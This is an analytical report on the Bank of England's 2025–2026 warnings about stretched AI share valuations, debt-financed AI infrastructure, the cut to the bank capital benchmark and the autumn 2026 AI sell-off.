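The report's larger claim was about how companies would pay for AI. By some industry estimates, AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over the next five years. The hyperscalers would fund much of this from their own cash, but the Committee expected about half to come from outside, mostly as debt. Bank staff estimated that new loans to AI companies through private markets and riskier parts of the credit market had already tripled between 2023 and 2024, and reached almost $100 billion so far in 2025.

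### How debt turns a fall in share prices into losses for lenders

The same bad news about AI can hurt both shareholders and lenders, although a fall in share prices does not by itself cause lenders a loss. According to Box C, a disappointing AI model, a survey showing slow adoption or poor company results could lead investors to expect lower profits from AI. Shares would fall, and so would the value of bonds and loans that AI companies had promised to repay out of those profits.

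Lenders' losses depend on how much of the project they financed. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, and weak demand for AI then cuts its value to $6 billion. If the company borrowed $5 billion, its shareholders lose $4 billion and the lenders can still recover all their money by selling the building and its chips. If it borrowed $8 billion, the shareholders lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $2 billion. A company in trouble would normally try to sell new shares or replace its old loans, but both become harder after a crash.

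Some of the borrowing is also hard to see. A holding company called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds to pay for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet. Investment banks and private credit funds make many of the loans to AI companies. They sell some of these loans on, or bundle them into collateralised loan obligations, which sell investors a share of the repayments. This spreads the losses, so each lender may lose less, but it also makes it hard to tell who will bear them. In a crisis, banks may therefore refuse to lend to anyone who might be holding bad loans.

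A British company with no connection to AI could then find it harder to borrow, especially if its bank had lost money on AI, directly or through loans to private credit funds. Box C adds that credit spreads could widen without any defaults, because AI companies were selling so many bonds that investors wanted a higher return to buy them all.

Losses could also reach British lenders through the American economy. Bank staff estimated that AI investment accounted for about half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. Shares had risen from 20% of American households' wealth to 34% since the 2008 financial crisis. A lasting fall in share prices would therefore reduce spending, and some American households and businesses would struggle to repay their loans from British banks.

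The December warning was mainly about what would happen if companies borrowed as much as they planned to, and the Bank did not describe the danger as imminent. As its staff had said in October, the boom had so far relied little on debt, which limited the risk of a severe crisis in the near term. The hyperscalers also had very high credit ratings. Staff looked for large hidden bets on AI shares made with borrowed money, similar to the bets that had brought down Archegos. They found none, although their data covered only contracts with at least one British party.

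Lenders could also lose money if AI succeeded. Investors told the Bank that very fast progress might make some software companies obsolete, and private credit funds had lent heavily to software companies. Insurance Journal reported that the British Private Equity & Venture Capital Association replied to the report by saying private capital had been resilient in past crises. The Bank accepted this but said private markets had never been through a broad economic crisis at their current size. It announced an exercise to test how banks and funds would behave in such a crisis.

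### The cut to the bank capital benchmark

On the day it published these warnings, the Committee lowered its benchmark for Tier 1 capital across the UK banking system from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses while a bank is still in business. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and other assets, with the riskier ones counting for more. Martin Arnold of the Financial Times asked Bailey at the press conference whether the Bank was easing the rules "at the worst possible time".

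The Committee based its case on how banks had changed since it first set the benchmark in 2015. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explained that some banks had become less important to the system and so needed smaller extra buffers. International rules known as Basel 3.1, due in January 2027, would also measure risks better and reduce the need for capital to cover measurement errors. Sam Woods, the deputy governor in charge of bank supervision, said actual requirements had already drifted down to about 13.5%, which left roughly half a percentage point of the reduction still to come.

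The Bank also cited its 2025 stress test, which simulated how the largest banks would cope with deep recessions in Britain and abroad, together with high inflation, rising interest rates and sharp falls in asset prices. The banks' combined ratio of common equity, the strongest kind of capital, fell from 14.5% to 11.0%. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings* (2025), that was 3.2 percentage points, or around £60 billion, above the level the Bank required them to keep in the test. The result depended partly on banks cutting dividends and bonuses during the simulated crisis.

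Most of that £60 billion existed only because banks had started with more capital than the rules required, so the test is weaker evidence for the cut than it looks. The Bank hoped that a lower benchmark would encourage them to use some of the excess for lending. Even if the banks had started one percentage point lower and suffered the same losses, they would still have ended at about 10%, above the required 7.8%.

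David Aikman and John Vickers, two former Bank officials who helped design the rules after the 2008 crisis, thought the cut was a mistake. In the podcast *The Bank of England's capital mistake?* (Phillips, Aikman and Vickers, 2026), they argued that the 2015 benchmark was already too low. It was based on the assumption that the authorities could wind up a failing bank without public money, yet Credit Suisse had needed a state-assisted rescue in 2023. They added that Britain's weaker public finances would make another crisis more costly, and that banks might spend the freed capital on dividends and share buybacks instead of lending. The podcast's summary says the cut could free roughly £30 billion, which looks high because the stress test figures imply that one percentage point was worth about £19 billion to the banks that took part.

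The Bank's own analysis partly supports the critics. It put 13% towards the lower end of the range that would do most for long-term growth, and Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, said it would be "unwise" to go further unless risks fell or banks measured them better. Morningstar's *Bank of England's Lowering of Capital Requirements Highlights UK Banking System Resilience* was more favourable, describing the decision as a sign of the progress banks had made over a decade.

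Bailey told Arnold that the benchmark applied across the whole economic cycle, so it did not depend on current conditions. That is a reasonable way to set a long-term benchmark. The Committee has the countercyclical capital buffer for temporary dangers, and could have raised it while lowering the benchmark. It kept the buffer at 2% because British households and companies had little debt by past standards and the borrowing that worried the Committee was mostly American.

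## Share prices and the Bank's assessments in 2026

American shares were worth more in early December 2026 than on the day of the Bank's warning, although an autumn sell-off in AI shares had erased much of the gain. The S&P 500 set a record on 6 October 2026 and had fallen more than 10% by 20 November.

| | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Close on 8 October 2025 (warning) | 6,754 | 23,043 |
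| Close on 4 December 2026 | 7,297 | 24,187 |
| Change since the warning | +8.0% | +5.0% |
| Fall from the October 2026 record | more than 10% by 20 November | about 12% by 5 November |

The Nasdaq closed at 24,315 on 5 November, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The record was therefore roughly 27,600, or 20% above the close on the day of the Bank's October 2025 warning. By 4 December, the index had lost about three quarters of that gain, based on closing prices in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

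### A poor start to the year, then a war

Investors sold hyperscalers' shares early in 2026 because they worried about how much the companies needed to borrow and whether their spending on AI would pay off, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). They also sold software companies' shares because they worried that AI was improving so quickly that it might take those companies' business. The same worry hurt the private credit funds that had lent to software companies. Several funds received unusually large withdrawal requests, and some limited how much investors could withdraw.

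In late February war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz effectively stopped, and oil rose above $100 a barrel. Shares fell, especially in Britain, Europe and Asia, which were more exposed to expensive energy than the United States. By the Committee's March meeting, the yield on ten-year government bonds had risen by 0.47 percentage points in the United States and 0.74 in Britain.

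Hedge funds cut their net borrowing against gilts by £19 billion, or 21%, and their selling added to the rise in British yields. The FPC had long worried about this kind of selling by indebted funds, but it began with energy prices rather than AI shares, and the gilt market kept working. The Committee thought the war could still hurt AI companies, because making chips and running data centres takes a lot of energy and the war could interrupt supplies of important chemicals. It still considered the companies' valuations "particularly stretched".

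### The July Financial Stability Report

Share prices recovered from their fall. The Bank of England said in its July Financial Stability Report that by 25 June the S&P 500 and Britain's FTSE 100 were both around 10% higher than at the time of the December report. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, had gained 97% since the start of the year. Strong profits explained part of the rise, but the excess CAPE yield had fallen further towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble.

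The Committee also calculated this measure without the 30 AI stocks that its staff had studied in October 2025. The result was still around its lowest since 2007, so the Committee concluded that optimism about AI was not the only reason shares looked expensive. This concern was broader than the one it had emphasised in October. But bond yields had also risen since the war began, and they, rather than share prices, may have caused part of the decline.

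AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500, compared with a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 accounted for around half the value of the world's listed shares, so American AI companies were worth about a quarter of the total. Bank staff had put AI companies' share of the S&P 500 at 44% in October 2025, but the Bank used a different list of companies for the newer figure, so the two figures don't show how much the share grew.

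The biggest change since December was in borrowing to buy shares. In December, Bank staff had looked for large hidden bets on AI shares and found none. By July, hedge funds were borrowing heavily from prime brokers, the divisions of banks that lend to them and handle their trades. Their prime brokerage balances for shares had reached a record, after growing by around 40% in a year, and their bets had become more concentrated in sectors such as chips.

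Small investors were borrowing too, through exchange-traded funds that promise a multiple of the market's daily return. A fund that has $100 million of its investors' money and promises twice the daily return on chip shares needs to hold $200 million of them. If the shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $180 million and the investors' money shrinks to $80 million, so the fund must sell $20 million of shares to restore the two-to-one ratio. After a 10% rise, it would have to buy $20 million. Funds like this therefore make both rises and falls larger. They held only about $200 billion in the United States, against $15 trillion in ordinary share funds, but the amount was growing quickly.

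Companies' plans to spend on AI had also grown. In December 2025 analysts expected the hyperscalers to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, and by July 2026 they expected over $1 trillion. The hyperscalers sold more bonds in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Committee thought the risk was building rapidly but was still contained, because AI companies had started the year with fairly little debt. It welcomed companies raising some of the new money by selling shares, including just under $85 billion raised by Alphabet.

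### The 45% scenario

The July report also estimated what a crash in AI shares could do to Britain. In the Bank staff's hypothetical scenario, investors lose confidence in how productive and profitable AI will be. American shares fall by 45% over 18 months, nearly as far as the S&P 500 fell in the two and a half years after the dot-com bubble. The dollar weakens for a long time, and companies' credit spreads widen by 3.5 percentage points. A British company whose own spread widened by that much would pay about £3.5 million a year more in interest if it had to replace a £100 million loan.

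UK output falls by 2.2% in the scenario. Staff attributed about 50% of the fall (1.1 percentage points) to wider credit spreads, which make borrowing more expensive, and about 36% (0.8 percentage points) to lower share prices. The larger effect of credit may help explain why the market falls of August 2024 and April 2025 did so little damage in Britain, since neither made credit scarce.

The Bank judged that UK banks would withstand the scenario because they had come through its 2024 and 2025 stress tests, which covered economic damage at least as severe. It added that a fall in share prices on its own was "unlikely to present a direct risk to UK financial stability".

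The result depends on the assumption that the markets for gilts and US government bonds keep working well as public debt rises. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious otherwise. The same report warned that hedge funds with losses on shares might sell government bonds to reduce their debts. The stress-test comparison also concerned damage to the economy, so it is less informative about what prime brokers would lose if a large hedge fund failed.

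### Warnings before the October peak

On 31 August Andrew Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Alencar (2026) reported in *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)* that he called the pricing of AI investments "stretched" and said that high borrowing could "amplify a future market correction".

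The FPC met on 25 September. By then government bond yields in several rich countries were at levels not seen since 2008, and the Committee thought that several weaknesses in the financial system were more likely to cause trouble at once than they had been in the summer. It also said that "market adjustments have been mostly gradual" and kept the countercyclical capital buffer at 2%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026).

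At the same time, the Committee was planning to relax the leverage ratio, a rule that limits how large a bank's total assets can be relative to its capital. The changes could let banks with big trading businesses expand their balance sheets by around 5%. The Bank hoped this would support lending and help the gilt market work smoothly. But the Committee found that hedge funds might use the extra room to borrow more against shares, which would raise the risk of losses for prime brokers and of a sharp fall in share prices, one of the dangers it was warning about. The Bank expects to consult on the changes in early 2027.

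Bailey told the BBC on 1 October that "you could see some correction of asset prices at some point". He said that every AI company was priced to be a winner but that not everybody wins, and gave Netscape as an example of an early leader in internet search that had disappeared. Netscape was in fact an early leader in web browsers. Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, also cited the Bank's estimate that companies around the world had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt by early September, more than twice the total for 2025.

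The S&P 500 peaked five days after the interview. The timing was probably luck, since Bailey gave no date and had been making much the same argument since December 2025.

### The autumn sell-off

The Nasdaq fell by 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. They also thought that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow data centre construction.

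Bailey returned to the subject in a lecture in Zurich on 9 November. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) reported him as saying that investors might be paying for gains that would come late or never, but also that investment in AI helped explain why the British economy had done better than expected.

The worst week ended on 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell by 3.7% and the Nasdaq dropped below its level at the start of the year. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* that the S&P 500 had its worst week in more than 18 months and its first fall of over 10% from a peak since March 2025. The companies in the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value that week, although prices partly recovered over the following days, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing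 Poses Threat* (2026).

### The November Financial Stability Report

The Bank of England published its next Financial Stability Report on 26 November. It described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made stress in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

The Bank expected the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Including chipmakers and data-centre operators, the AI industry was borrowing more than the British government. The Bank thought borrowing on this scale might be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make the AI industry's own borrowing more expensive.

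The Bank also estimated that the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments came to slightly more than $4 trillion. This includes money already borrowed, leases, promises to buy goods and services, guarantees and backup loans, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The figure is the total the companies could have to pay, so it is far larger than any plausible estimate of losses. Much of it would be harmless if AI revenues grew as planned, because the companies would be paying for computing power they could use or sell.

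Circular financing makes it hard to know whether they could. A hyperscaler might help pay for a data centre, sell equipment to it and rent its computing power. Each contract adds to one company's revenue, and lenders may treat that revenue as evidence of demand. But if the hyperscaler cuts its spending, the data centre can lose its investor and its main customer at once.

The Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) that, even after the sell-off, the Bank thought share prices looked high on some measures and depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits that investors expected from AI. A 10% fall in share prices would make only a small difference to valuations, lowering a CAPE ratio of 40 to 36 if nothing else changed.

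Hedge funds had made the fall in share prices worse by reducing their debts, as the Committee had feared in July, but the effect on other markets was limited. Gilts traded normally, and the clearest sign of strain in credit was wider spreads for lower-rated AI companies. French government bonds came under pressure, and selling by hedge funds seems to have added to it, but the Bank mainly blamed France's public finances and politics. The Committee was due to meet on 19 November, the day before the S&P 500's 3.7% drop, so its judgement may not fully reflect the worst of the selling.

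The European Central Bank (ECB) broadly agreed. Its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), also from November, said valuations relied on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing made it hard to measure real demand for AI. The ECB thought euro area banks had little direct exposure to AI shares but could lose money through their links with investment funds and other non-banks.

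### Did the Bank foresee the causes?

Shares fell again on 4 December, when the Nasdaq lost 2.4%. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. Its latest model, GPT-6.2, had received a muted response. Nvidia fell by almost 8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Oracle's shares dropped to their lowest price in more than three years.

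In its October record, the Committee said that slow adoption of AI or stronger competition could lower expected profits, and OpenAI's shortfall is the closest match to that warning. It is hard to tell which of the two caused the shortfall, because customers may have moved to other AI companies instead of spending less. The news came two months after the peak, so it can't explain most of the fall.

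The worry about data centres partly matches another item on the Committee's list, bottlenecks in building AI infrastructure. The Committee had in mind shortages of power, data and commodities, whereas investors in November were also worried about politics. None of the main reports attributed the sell-off to a breakthrough that would let AI companies need fewer chips.

Doubts about financing were central to the December report and were already hurting the hyperscalers' shares in early 2026, but the October record did not include them among the AI risks. It discussed government debt and higher bond yields as a separate danger. It also mentioned that conflict in the Middle East might disrupt energy supplies, but noted that oil prices had come down.

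Higher interest rates can lower share prices even if nobody changes their mind about AI. In the dividend discount model, if investors expect growth of 5.5% and raise the return they require from 8% to 8.5%, the price falls from 40 to about 33 times next year's dividend, a drop of 17%. The ten-year US government bond yielded just over 5% in early December, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates within days. But rates can't explain the fall in technology shares on 4 December, because bond yields also fell that day. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported that weak employment figures had led traders to expect fewer rate rises in 2027.

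The first risk on the Committee's list, disappointing progress in AI, did not materialise. The Bank's July report cited estimates by METR, an independent research organisation, that the best models had a 50% success rate on software tasks that would take a human expert 16 hours. In 2025 the figure had been several hours. In November the Bank said that capabilities had continued to grow, particularly those of AI agents and of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It discussed cheap open-weight models as a security risk, but they also compete with the products that OpenAI and others sell. AI progress can therefore be bad for the companies that investors have backed, and in the autumn of 2026 their shares fell while the technology was improving quickly.
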